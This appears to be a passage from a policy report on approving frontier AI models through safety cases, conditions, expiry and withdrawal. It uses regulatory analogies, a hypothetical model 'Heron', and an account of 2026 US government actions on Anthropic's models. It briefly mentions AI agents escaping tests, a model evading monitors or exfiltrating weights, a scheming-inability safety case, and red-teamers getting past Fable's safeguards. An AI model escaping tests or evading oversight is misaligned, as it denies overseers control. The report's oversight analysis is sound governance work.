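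| Approve with conditions | The argument holds as long as certain safeguards stay in place | Deploy while it maintains the safeguards |
| Approve | No open doubt could change the conclusion, or the official has accepted those that could | Deploy within the terms of the top-level claim |

Officials may be tempted to return a case when they should refuse it, because returning it causes less conflict. The developer can then spend months answering new questions. To prevent this, each return should list exactly what evidence is missing, and the official should have a deadline.

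The Pentagon recently adopted rules of this kind for its anti-drone equipment. According to the announcement, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, officials must give a written reason for any denial, and an applicant who has waited 30 days notifies the Secretary's office. The announcement includes no such requirement for approvals. An official who has to justify only denials will find it easier to approve, so an AI regime should require written reasons for both approvals and denials.

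An official who grants a limited approval has to define who qualifies. Executive Order 14409 provides for early access to frontier models by "trusted partners", but the Federation of American Scientists points out that the government has published no criteria for choosing them. The federation wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria based on what each partner does. Without them, a company that the government leaves out can't tell whether the reason was security or politics.

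Conditions of approval need the same precision. "Northgate will monitor for misuse" is so vague that Northgate could hardly breach it. A better condition would require Northgate's staff to stop at least 95% of mock attacks each month, with the reviewer choosing the attackers. If the staff failed, Northgate would have to suspend new accounts.

Officials can also misuse conditions by approving a model now and asking for the evidence later. A condition can make up for a missing safeguard if the developer has to add the safeguard before release, but it can't make up for missing evidence in the same way, because the public bears the risk while the developer gathers the evidence. The Pentagon's anti-drone rules encourage interim and conditional approvals only when testing already supports a low or manageable risk. The main exception to requiring evidence first is a small trial that the developer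 can quickly reverse, which may be the only way to learn how people will use a model.

### Nuclear material launched into space

Some spacecraft carry radioactive material for heat or power, and a failed launch could expose people on the ground to it. In August 2019, President Trump set out who may authorise such launches in National Security Presidential Memorandum 20 (NSPM-20), which the White House published as *Launch of Spacecraft Containing Space Nuclear Systems*. The memorandum's exact figures may have been amended since.

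The agency that sponsors the mission, such as NASA, is responsible for a safety analysis report, which has to include an estimate of the chance that an accident gives any member of the public a serious dose of radiation. Doses are measured in rem, and an average American receives about 0.6 rem a year from all sources. The guidelines allow a probability of at most 1 in 100 for a dose between 0.025 and 5 rem, 1 in 10,000 for a dose between 5 and 25 rem, and 1 in 100,000 for anything higher.

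A separate set of thresholds determines who decides. The tiers also depend on the amount of radioactive material, which the memorandum measures in multiples of the A2 value. The International Atomic Energy Agency sets this value for each material in its transport rules.

| Tier | Which launches | Does the review board examine the analysis? | Who authorises a government launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
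| I | Up to 100,000 times the A2 value, unless a higher tier applies | No | The head of the sponsoring agency |
| II | More than 100,000 times the A2 value, or at least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose of 5 to 25 rem, or a reactor using low-enriched uranium | Yes | The head of the sponsoring agency, after considering the review |
| III | At least a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of a dose above 25 rem, or a reactor using any other nuclear fuel | Yes | The President, or in most cases the President's science office |

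Suppose NASA calculates that a probe has a 1 in 400,000 chance of giving someone more than 25 rem. That is within the guideline of 1 in 100,000, but the decision still goes to the White House because a chance greater than 1 in 1,000,000 puts the launch in Tier III. The guidelines are not absolute limits, since agencies only have to "seek to ensure" that missions meet them.

The Interagency Nuclear Safety Review Board reviews the analysis in Tiers II and III. Its members come from the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Transportation, the Environmental Protection Agency and NASA, and sometimes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They look for gaps and can recommend more analysis, but they don't do their own. They start once the mission has a conceptual design, while a gap is still fairly easy to fix. They report their findings to the head of the sponsoring agency but have no veto.

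This is close to how a reviewer of an AI safety case would work, and the early start is worth copying. The board is less independent than it looks, though. In Tiers I and II, the head of the agency that wants to launch also authorises the launch. That official can cite national security to restrict a board member's part in a review, after consulting the President's national security adviser.

A private launch is a closer parallel to a frontier model. The Secretary of Transportation decides on the licence in all three tiers, so the company never approves its own mission.

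### Cloud services for federal agencies

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) covers cloud services that federal agencies want to use. In its traditional form, the cloud company hires an accredited assessor, who tests the service's security and reports the weaknesses. The company fixes some of them and writes a plan with dates for the rest. An authorising official at the agency that wants the service then reads the report and the plan. The official can accept the remaining risk on the agency's behalf by signing an authorisation to operate. Other agencies can reuse the report, but each must make its own decision.

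FedRAMP has been moving towards automated checks since 2025, which is changing the paperwork. But in October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists still said that agencies make the final decision themselves.

For AI, the dated plan may be the most useful part. If Northgate had to give every open defeater a deadline and a responsible employee, the official could see which ones it was neglecting. The signature also matters, because one named person has accepted the remaining weaknesses and can't later say the assessor made the decision.

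The two decisions differ in who bears the risk. A federal agency that accepts a weakness in its email service mostly endangers its own work and data, although those data often concern the public. An official who approves Heron accepts a risk on behalf of the people who drink the water, which is a good reason to choose a more senior official than the one who approves an email service.

### Autonomous weapons

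Once activated, an autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires three senior officials to approve such a weapon before formal development begins, and three to approve it again before the armed forces start using it.

The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both decisions. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment joins them for the second. A working group of lawyers, testers, AI specialists and military staff supports them.

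The first decision is mainly about the design and plans. Officials verify, for instance, that the weapon will stay within the time and area its commander intended, and that someone has planned realistic tests. By the second decision they need results, including some from tests against an enemy who interferes with the weapon. They also check that operators can switch it off, that programmers can correct it quickly, and that someone will monitor it in use. A similar pair of decisions might suit frontier models, one before a large training run and one before release, because a developer that has spent a billion dollars on a model will be reluctant to change it.

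Many weapons do not need this senior review. It does not apply if a person selects the targets, if a supervised system defends a base or ship by attacking incoming weapons and other equipment, or if a weapon uses only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities.

The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, either. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) tries to correct the common misconception that it does. The directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes an earlier government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning depends on the weapon and the setting. The directive also sets no acceptable failure rate. The three officials must therefore decide what is good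 enough as well as whether the weapon achieves it, much as someone approving a frontier model must.

#### The waiver

The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", at the request of any of the four officials who take part in it. The directive does not define urgent need. Human Rights Watch (2023) counts the waiver among the policy's significant loopholes.

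It is hard to know how well the review works, because there is little sign that the Pentagon has used it. In 2019 a spokesperson said that no weapon had been required to go through it. Breaking Defense (2023) infers that either no proposed weapon had met the criteria or officials had waived the review for any that did. The review may also have discouraged people from proposing such weapons, since some defence leaders treated it as a bureaucratic barrier, according to Lawfare. The 2023 version was meant to help by making the requirements clearer.

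Congress has since required the Secretary, under the defence act for fiscal year 2026, to notify the defence committees in writing of any waiver of the review. The text in AGORA's *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* extends this to any successor directive. The Secretary must also report every year until 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons the department has approved and deployed.

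Other departments have weaker safeguards. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* reports that the chief AI officer of the Department of Homeland Security can now waive any requirement of the department's AI policy, including its bans on certain uses. The officer must coordinate with other officials and record the reasons, and can't override laws or governmentwide policy, but waivers aren't limited to emergencies.

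An AI approval system will probably need a waiver too. A government might want to use Heron immediately to help defend against an ongoing attack. The waiver should then cover only that use, expire within weeks, and go to the legislature with written reasons.

#### Is the directive still in force?

The 2023 directive may not last much longer. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, President Trump gave the department 90 days to update it and ordered annual reviews after that. The update was due around 3 September, but there was no public report of one by early December, so the 2023 text appears to still be in force.

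US senator Gallego (2026) warned in a letter to the defense secretary that a rushed update could weaken the reviews and lead to deaths from friendly fire. But rules from 2023 could easily be out of date, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that the directive has never had a fixed revision cycle before. An annual review is sensible for any rule about AI, provided the reviewing officials are free to tighten the rule as well as loosen it.

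An official who approves a system on condition that someone monitors it should also ask for that person's name, because a written requirement needs someone to carry it out. In October the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a survey of officials working on ten Pentagon AI projects. Three of the ten did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Some projects were at an early stage, and not all would need the senior review.

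### How senior should the official be?

An official's authority matters most when a review's findings are unwelcome. If another department badly wants Heron, a mid-level official may not be able to insist on better evidence. A senior official can also reduce the risk in ways that Northgate can't, such as by getting other agencies to help water utilities repair known flaws before the release. That might do more good than another change to Heron.

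Senior officials can also consider matters outside the safety analysis. A space reactor that uses highly enriched uranium goes to Tier III however small the chance of an accident, because the fuel raises concerns about the spread of nuclear weapons. An expert on radiation doses might have no reason to think about that. For Heron, the equivalent might be the effect on an ally whose water systems are older and easier to attack.

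Having an official decide also adds political responsibility, which is separate from legal responsibility if the approved system does harm. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a cabinet secretary, but neither can do much about a reviewer. This advantage shrinks when a lower-ranking official makes the decision. The director of the White House science office can authorise Tier III launches outside the military and intelligence agencies without sending them to the President.

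The main drawback of having senior officials decide is that they usually know little about the technology. They depend on a summary and on whoever explains it to them, so a confident adviser can influence them more than the evidence does. Better summaries help, but an official who can't tell a strong test from a weak one will still struggle when experts disagree. A technical adviser who works for neither the developer nor the reviewer seems well worth the cost.

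Political pressure is harder to fix. In a June memorandum, President Trump told national security agencies to make the most advanced models available "without delay", and under the Pentagon's anti-drone rules, approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that the Pentagon punished Anthropic earlier in 2026 for refusing to remove limits on the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. An under secretary there probably risks more by refusing a weapon than by approving one. Civil servants with protected jobs may find it easier to refuse, but they have less power to prevent others from overruling them.

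Decisions also take longer when they need a more senior official, because there are few senior officials and they have many other things to do. If every new model needed a cabinet secretary's signature, the secretary would either delay harmless releases or sign without reading the safety cases.

A tiered system is the best answer to most of these problems. The head of a technical agency could decide ordinary cases and send only the most dangerous ones to a more senior official. In 2026, by contrast, the White House controlled releases case by case. Nobody can yet calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe well enough to sort models by it, but some of the nuclear tiers depend on facts that are easy to check, such as the type of fuel. Tiers for AI could start the same way. A model could go to a senior official if its developer plans to publish its weights or if it exceeds a set threshold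 for cyber capabilities.

### A decision about Heron

Northgate has blocked connections between Heron and outside scanning programs, and amateurs again solve 5 of the 40 tasks. Northgate has also added a third sub-claim to deal with the password email, and wants to release Heron to the public. The reviewer's second report has two main findings.

The new sub-claim C is that Heron does not help an amateur trick an employee into giving up a password. Northgate's evidence is that Heron refused 290 of 300 requests to write an email for this purpose. But all 300 requests openly mentioned deception, and an amateur could instead ask for an urgent notice from the computer department, so the reviewer finds sub-claim C unsupported. It may still be true, since amateurs can already copy such emails from the internet, but nobody has compared what they can do with and without Heron.

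Sub-claim B, on Northgate's security staff, covers every subscriber, but all 200 mock attackers used accounts they had bought directly from Northgate. The company also plans to sell Heron through resellers, and its staff can't see what the resellers' customers do. The reviewer finds the claim too broad because the evidence covers only direct subscribers.

One member of the review team dissents and thinks the mock attackers, who were Northgate's own employees, were too easy to catch. This reviewer would approve nothing until outsiders have repeated the test. Northgate replies that it will give up the resellers for now, and asks the official to accept the password email as a residual risk.

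The official can't justify a full approval while sub-claim C is unsupported. But neither finding shows that Heron is dangerous, so a refusal would go too far. The official sends the public release back for another round. Meanwhile, Northgate may offer Heron for 90 days to 60 named water companies and security firms, whose professionals will use it to look for flaws. Anonymous amateurs should not have access, so the gap in sub-claim C matters much less.

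This restriction also depends on the claim that an amateur can't get hold of one of the accounts, and that claim needs evidence. The official attaches four conditions.

| Condition | Which doubt it addresses | How the reviewer checks it, and what happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Only named employees of the 60 organisations may log in, each with a physical security key | Sub-claim C is unsupported for the public | Before launch, the reviewer tries 20 times to get an account under a false name. Any success delays the launch |
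| Northgate sells nothing through resellers | Sub-claim B is too broad | The reviewer inspects the list of accounts every month. Northgate closes any reseller's account the same day |
| An outside team makes 100 new mock attacks within 30 days | The dissent | If more than five get through, the approval ends |
| Before any public release, amateurs try to write convincing emails with and without Heron | Sub-claim C is unsupported | The reviewer reports the results, and the official makes a new decision |

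The third condition lets Northgate start before all the evidence is in. That is tolerable only because there are few users and Northgate can cut off their access within hours. The limit is five rather than two because, if 2% of attacks really get through, as in Northgate's own test, chance alone would push the result above two about a third of the time.

#### Deciding without a risk threshold

The official can do all this without deciding how much risk is acceptable. The decision on the public release will be harder, because the government has said it won't accept the risk of a break-in at a water utility but hasn't named a probability. If the official takes that literally, no useful model could pass.

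If real attacks succeed as often as the mock ones did, 2% of the time, and independently of each other, the chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is:

1 − 0.98<sup>n</sup>

The chance of at least one break-in is about 18% with ten attempts in six months and about 64% with 50. Nobody knows how many amateurs will try, and 200 mock attacks are too few to measure the success rate precisely. The rate could plausibly be as high as 4.5%, which would raise the chance with 50 attempts to 90%.

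For a nuclear launch, the official could compare such figures with a published guideline, but for Heron there is nothing to compare them with. The official therefore can't truthfully tell the public that Heron meets the safety standard, or tell Northgate how many mock attacks it has to stop to earn a full release. An official who approved Heron and refused a rival's model would find it hard to show that both companies had faced the same test, or to defend the refusal in a court that expected clear standards.

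Even without a threshold, the official can refuse a case because a claim is false or return it because evidence is missing. The official can also propose a threshold, publish the reasons and ask the government to adopt it before the next case arrives. Proposing a threshold would be a political judgement, but so is approving or refusing any case, and Northgate and the public could at least dispute a published number.

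Suppose the official proposes that a public release may carry at most a 5% chance of a break-in over six months, and assumes 50 attempts. To meet that limit, no more than about 1 attack in 1,000 could succeed, which is roughly 20 times better than Northgate's result. Northgate's staff would have to stop about 2,900 mock attacks in a row to show this at the usual 95% confidence level. Northgate might decide to keep selling Heron to water companies instead of releasing it to the public.

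## Updates, internal use and withdrawal of approval

Suppose Northgate's engineers had been using Heron for four months before the official approved the 90-day trial. Their version refused no requests and could change the company's own code. The safety case doesn't cover this use, because its top-level claim is about subscribers. Northgate will also keep updating Heron after release, and any update may make the official's evidence out of date. A single approval at release therefore comes too late to cover the engineers' use and may not remain valid for updated versions.

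*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies often run internal models with fewer safeguards and wider permissions, sometimes including the power to launch training runs. Outside users and journalists can spot problems with a public model but not with an internal one. Anthropic held its Mythos model back from February to June 2026, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, and an official who decided only at release would have had no say over what the company did with it in those months. A release decision also would not have covered the tests from which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents escaped.

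### Choosing when to decide

| Decision point | What the official could prevent | Evidence available by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before large-scale training | The model's existence, and so its theft | Forecasts, tests of smaller models, checks on the developer's security |
| Before internal deployment | Sabotage or accidents inside the company, and use of the model to build a stronger one | Tests of the model itself in a closed environment |
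| Before release | Misuse by the public, and publication of the weights | The same tests, plus experience of internal use |
| After a significant change | New risks from a new version, tool or use | All of the above, plus reports from users |

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants rules that would block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Before training there is no model to test, so the official would be approving a plan, not a claim that the finished model is safe. The official can still check whether Northgate could protect the weights from thieves, and when it will stop to run tests. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes evaluations during training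 as well as after it. The EU Code of Practice, reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, already has companies run lighter tests at trigger points they set themselves, such as a given amount of computing.

An approval decision before internal deployment seems to be the most useful addition to the decision at release. At that point the model exists, so reviewers can test it, but it has not yet had access to anything important. Testing also requires running the model, so the decision should come when Northgate wants to move Heron from a closed test environment into ordinary work. The official could grant permissions in stages, letting Heron read code before it may change any and giving it access to training runs last.

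This needs a separate safety case with its own top-level claim, perhaps that Heron, with the listed permissions, cannot send its weights outside Northgate or switch off its monitors. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) sorts the information developers should provide into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The official could organise the first request under those headings.

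Limits on internal use are hard to enforce. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Tech Trenches objects that the company decides what counts as such research and that no outsider can check the dates. A resident reviewer with access to the logs could check both. Without one, the official would have to take Northgate's word for when internal use began.

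Current law gives officials little information about internal use. The EU's model report comes too late to help with internal use before release. According to Kwon and Casper, California requires confidential summaries of the risks from internal use, but not the test data behind them.

### How long an approval should last

Reviewers should ask how long a safety case is valid and why, according to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Google DeepMind had set its alert thresholds so that if a model stayed below them, the company could assume the same of any model it built before the next regular round of tests. But DeepMind was also working to add some of the abilities that would undermine its case, because a model that understands its situation is a better product. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to state in the case what observed behaviour would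 invalidate it.

A case also needs an expiry date, because changes can go unnoticed. Under the Code, companies must update a model report if any of the voiding conditions they listed in it occurs. They must also send an update on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model hasn't changed, a more capable one is less than a month away, or the model is about as safe as one already assessed.

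Choosing a voiding observation takes care because chance alone can trigger it. Suppose Northgate repeats the 40 practice tasks every month with new amateurs, and the last group solved 5. If the approval lapsed whenever a group solved 8 or more, chance would end it in about half of all six-month periods, even if Heron's true rate stayed at 5 in 40. With a limit of 11, that would happen in only about 5% of them. But the higher limit is slower to detect a real change. If the true rate doubled to 10 in 40, there would be about an 80% chance that a group would reach the limit within three months.

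#### What the pace of progress implies

METR's November investigation gives the best available figure for how quickly an approval goes out of date. Anthropic's models have improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), measured on the company's own index of benchmarks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). An official who thought six months was the right period of validity at the old pace would now want a little over three months (6 / 1.9), with a range of about two to four. The official also needs to see unreleased models, because Mowshowitz points out that the public ones alone do not clearly show the acceleration.

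These figures may be too high. METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much slower progress on real work than popular forecasts imply. But even the OpenAI data show rapid change. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the estimated success rate of agents on research tasks that take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. A test showing that a model lacked a skill in March would be weak evidence that the company's newest model lacked it in October.

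The pace matters less for a model that stays the same. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* treats an evaluation as valid until the next update if the model doesn't learn during use. This slightly overstates how long an evaluation stays valid, because the tools around a model also improve. A free scanning program was enough to make an unchanged Heron dangerous.

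Six months therefore seems a reasonable maximum for approval to last when a model is unchanged and runs on the developer's own servers. About three months would suit a frontier model that the company uses internally and keeps improving. A system that learns continuously needs continuous testing, since the version that reviewers tested may no longer exist a week later. Even these periods may soon be too long. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the following 12 months, although it had little confidence in that conclusion.

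Six people working part-time took three months to review DeepMind's case, so three-month approval periods would require continuous full reviews. The official needs a way to allow some changes without another full review.

### Approving changes in advance

A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety. This is awkward for AI software that improves with retraining. Since December 2022 the law has let the FDA authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without seeking new authorisation.

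FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts in detail, and the August 2025 version keeps them. The manufacturer describes each change, explains how it will develop and test the change, and assesses the benefits and risks. For example, a company whose software assesses photographs of skin lesions might plan to retrain the software on data from more patients and to accept photographs from a new make of camera. For each change, it would name the test data and the accuracy that the new version must reach. If the retrained version fell short, the company could not release it under the plan.

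The FDA recommends that a plan contain only a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, and the device must keep its intended use. The agency is open to automatic updates but suggests that manufacturers set clear limits on them. A significant change outside the plan probably needs a new submission. The guidance includes a flowchart for deciding whether one is needed (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new submission. A company that departs from its plan risks a court order or the seizure of its devices.

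For a general-purpose model, the method works well for small changes and badly for the ones that matter most. The official might sort Northgate's plans for Heron like this:

| Planned change | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A stricter filter on emails that ask for passwords | Authorise in advance if Heron passes the agreed tests | The effect is narrow and easy to test |
| More computing time for each answer | The reviewer reruns the 40 tasks first | The model stays the same but may become more capable |
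| Access to outside scanning programs | New approval | Earlier tests showed that this makes Heron dangerous |
| Further training to improve its programming | New approval | Nobody can list everything else that might improve |

The requirement to keep the intended use unchanged restricts skin-lesion software, but it hardly restricts a model that people use for everything from essays to code. Tests of such a model are also less informative. A device maker checks its software's answers against known diagnoses, whereas Northgate has to show that a dangerous ability is absent, and its model may score low only because the test was poor.

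The FDA leaves testing under a plan to the manufacturer and doesn't intend to review the adequacy of those changes again. For Heron, the reviewer should run at least some of the tests and keep them secret, so that Northgate can't train the model to pass. Each new version should also be compared with the version that the official approved, not just the one before it. Otherwise ten updates could each let amateurs solve one more task without any single update looking important. Similarly, US law requires manufacturers that seek clearance because their device resembles an existing one to compare it with the version of the existing device that the FDA authorised, before any changes under a plan.

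### Withdrawing approval

An official can withdraw approval in time only if someone notices the problem and reports it. The Code suggests several ways companies can monitor a released model, including paying outsiders to find flaws and watching public forums and known malware. It also requires them, in most cases, to give independent evaluators free access to the most capable public version and to the version with the fewest safeguards, which is more useful for finding out what an attacker could do if the safeguards failed.

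The Code gives a company two days to first report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm. Each deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. A water utility could discover a break-in long before Northgate connects it with Heron, so utilities should be able to report directly to the official. The deadlines don't apply to near misses, although a near miss can oblige the company to update its model report. An approval should also require prompt reports of near misses, since they may be the only warning.

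The official needs the power to suspend a model quickly on reasonable suspicion, and the power to withdraw approval through a slower process that gives the developer a chance to answer. Heron's approval could state when each power would apply.

| Trigger | What the official does | Notice |
|---|---|---|
| Someone is using Heron to attack a utility | Suspends the accounts involved, or the whole service if that is not enough | None, but written reasons within three days |
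| A voiding observation, with no known attack | Stops new accounts and withdraws approval unless Northgate resolves the doubt | 14 days |
| The approval is about to expire and Northgate has no valid new case | Lets the approval end | 60 days before the expiry date |

Notice matters because people come to depend on a model, and a model can be withdrawn, as Claude Fable 5 was in 2026. If Heron were withdrawn overnight, the water companies in the trial might have to leave repairs half finished. Going back to an earlier approved version would often do less damage, but only if Northgate had kept that version running and its safety case still held.

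The order should also say whether Northgate may keep using Heron internally. If the problem is misuse by subscribers, engineers probably need to use the model to find a fix. If Heron has been evading its monitors, internal use may be the most dangerous use.

A route back to approval gives the developer a reason to report problems instead of hiding them. The old safety case is a good starting point for regaining approval. Britain's AI Security Institute, UK AISI, gives the example of a team that learns of a newly published way round a model's safeguards and checks whether the safety case already covers it. If it does, the safeguards may be sufficient. If not, Northgate has a new defeater to resolve, and the reviewer can limit the next round to the claims it affects. The official should also have a deadline for deciding whether to restore approval, because otherwise a suspension could become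 a permanent ban that nobody has to justify.

### Published weights

Almost none of this works once a developer has published a model's weights. If Northgate published Heron's weights, it could no longer update every copy, see what people did with the model or close their accounts. It would have to remove "for the next six months" and "running on Northgate's servers" from its top-level claim, because the copies would have no expiry date and could run on anyone's computer. It would also have to drop sub-claim B, since its security staff couldn't monitor the model there.

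The remaining claims would have to hold against anything users might do to Heron, including retraining it to remove its refusals. Users could remove Northgate's block on scanning programs, so the official should refuse to let Northgate publish Heron's weights, even if the hosted service is safe enough to approve.

In a less clear case, the developer could start with a hosted service. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) includes gradual, gated and hosted release among the strategies that might suit different levels of risk, and the Code counts initially withholding downloadable weights as a safety measure. A few months of hosted use would show what people try to do with a model but not what they could do without the safeguards, so the reviewer would still have to retrain a copy, give it the best available tools and test it. The result should leave a wide margin for future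 tools.

Officials have fair reasons not to be too strict about publishing weights. Published weights let outside researchers study a model closely, and a small utility could run it without sending its secrets to Northgate. Refusing approval also achieves little if equally capable weights are already public. For a similar reason, the Code exempts a model from its security requirements if it is less capable than one anyone can download. An official should compare the models on the particular harm, because a model that is weaker overall may still be better at attacking water utilities.

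If an official approves publication and it turns out to be a mistake, the official can still stop Northgate from publishing improved versions and ask download sites to remove the files. That would deter casual users, but serious attackers will have kept their copies, so helping the utilities repair the flaws that Heron can find would be more urgent.

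## How the United States government controlled releases in 2026

In June 2026 the US government cut off public access to one frontier model and delayed the release of another, although no law required developers to get approval. Officials settled both cases within weeks, mostly in phone calls and private meetings. Much of the public information about their reasons comes from the two companies and anonymous officials. The White House has since completed a framework for reviewing such models but refused to publish it.

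| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Early April | Anthropic announces Mythos and gives it only to selected partners |
| Late May | The White House cancels the signing of a draft order on frontier models |
| 2 June | President Trump signs Executive Order 14409 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to trusted partners |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department imposes export controls, and Anthropic switches both models off |
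| 26 June | The government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI starts a limited preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls, and Fable 5 returns the next day |
| 8 July | The administration reportedly clears GPT-5.6 for wide release |
| Early August | The administration reportedly completes its framework |

### From Mythos to an executive order

Mythos is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic said it was too dangerous for the general public and gave it to a small group of organisations through Project Glasswing to use for defence. Independent groups and companies confirmed some of the risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*.

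Officials soon had a say in who belonged to that group. Two unnamed White House officials described this in *How Anthropic lost the White House's trust*, a Washington Post report reprinted by The Spokesman-Review. One said that Anthropic had submitted a list of 111 organisations due to receive Mythos, and that the government had approved it. Anthropic later disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One of these was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. Anthropic quickly ended that company's access, and a person close to Anthropic denied that it had withheld the name. If the officials' account is right, the government was already approving Mythos's users without a published procedure.

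The White House was also drafting an order on frontier models, and some officials had publicly compared the planned oversight to the Food and Drug Administration. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that a late May draft would have given the government access to a model for up to 90 days. The White House had invited technology executives to the signing but cancelled the event after a night of lobbying by Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks. The final order cut the period to 30 days. Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could now comply without delaying a release. He also said the order was meant only for models with a large jump in cyber abilities, such as Mythos, and not for every new version, according to CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*.

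### What Executive Order 14409 provides

The section on frontier models in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) gave several agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to set up a classified benchmark and a voluntary framework.

The benchmark measures a model's cyber abilities, and the NSA director consults other officials before deciding which models are covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may never learn how close its model came to the threshold.

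Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is building is covered. It can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and can work with officials to choose those partners.

The order counts the 30 days back from the release to partners, though news reports often describe the period as 30 days before public release. If Northgate planned to give Heron to water companies on 1 September and to the public on 1 October, the government's access could start on 2 August, 60 days before the public release.

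The order doesn't specify what happens if officials dislike what they find. It doesn't require a safety case or an outside reviewer, and it doesn't designate anyone to approve or refuse a release. It also wouldn't cover a model that was dangerous only because it could help someone make a biological weapon.

One clause of the order states that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes the export controls that followed ten days later as a stark contradiction of the order. They probably didn't contradict it legally, because the clause limits only its own section, and a later section preserves agencies' powers under other laws, including export control. But a developer who read the order on 2 June would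 have had little reason to expect the controls.

### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Fable 5, the public version, had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners.

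The government knew about the release beforehand. In the weeks before it, US officials, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The Decoder, citing the news site The Information, reported that officials raised no objection when Anthropic announced its plans.

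The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible* reports that some unnamed officials later accused Anthropic of ignoring the new executive order and releasing Fable before the government had set up its clearinghouse. This complaint is weak because the order made the clearinghouse responsible for coordinating work to find and fix software flaws, not for approving models. The voluntary framework, which does concern models, did not exist yet.

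#### Three days in June

The trouble began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The reporters' sources said Jassy told Bessent that other companies' models were a concern too.

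Accounts of the next day differ. Politico reported, according to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, that officials spent about 24 hours trying to get Anthropic to take Fable down voluntarily. A senior White House official called the export controls "a last resort". But a source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the warning that it saw Fable as a national security threat, and that the company then had 90 minutes to act.

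The directive arrived at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. It barred every foreign national from using either model, including those living in the United States and those working for Anthropic. Export law allows this because it can treat giving technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company said the letter gave no details of the security concern and officials had described their evidence only verbally.

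#### Was the finding serious enough?

Anthropic found that several less capable models, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws as Fable. In one case Fable had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same.

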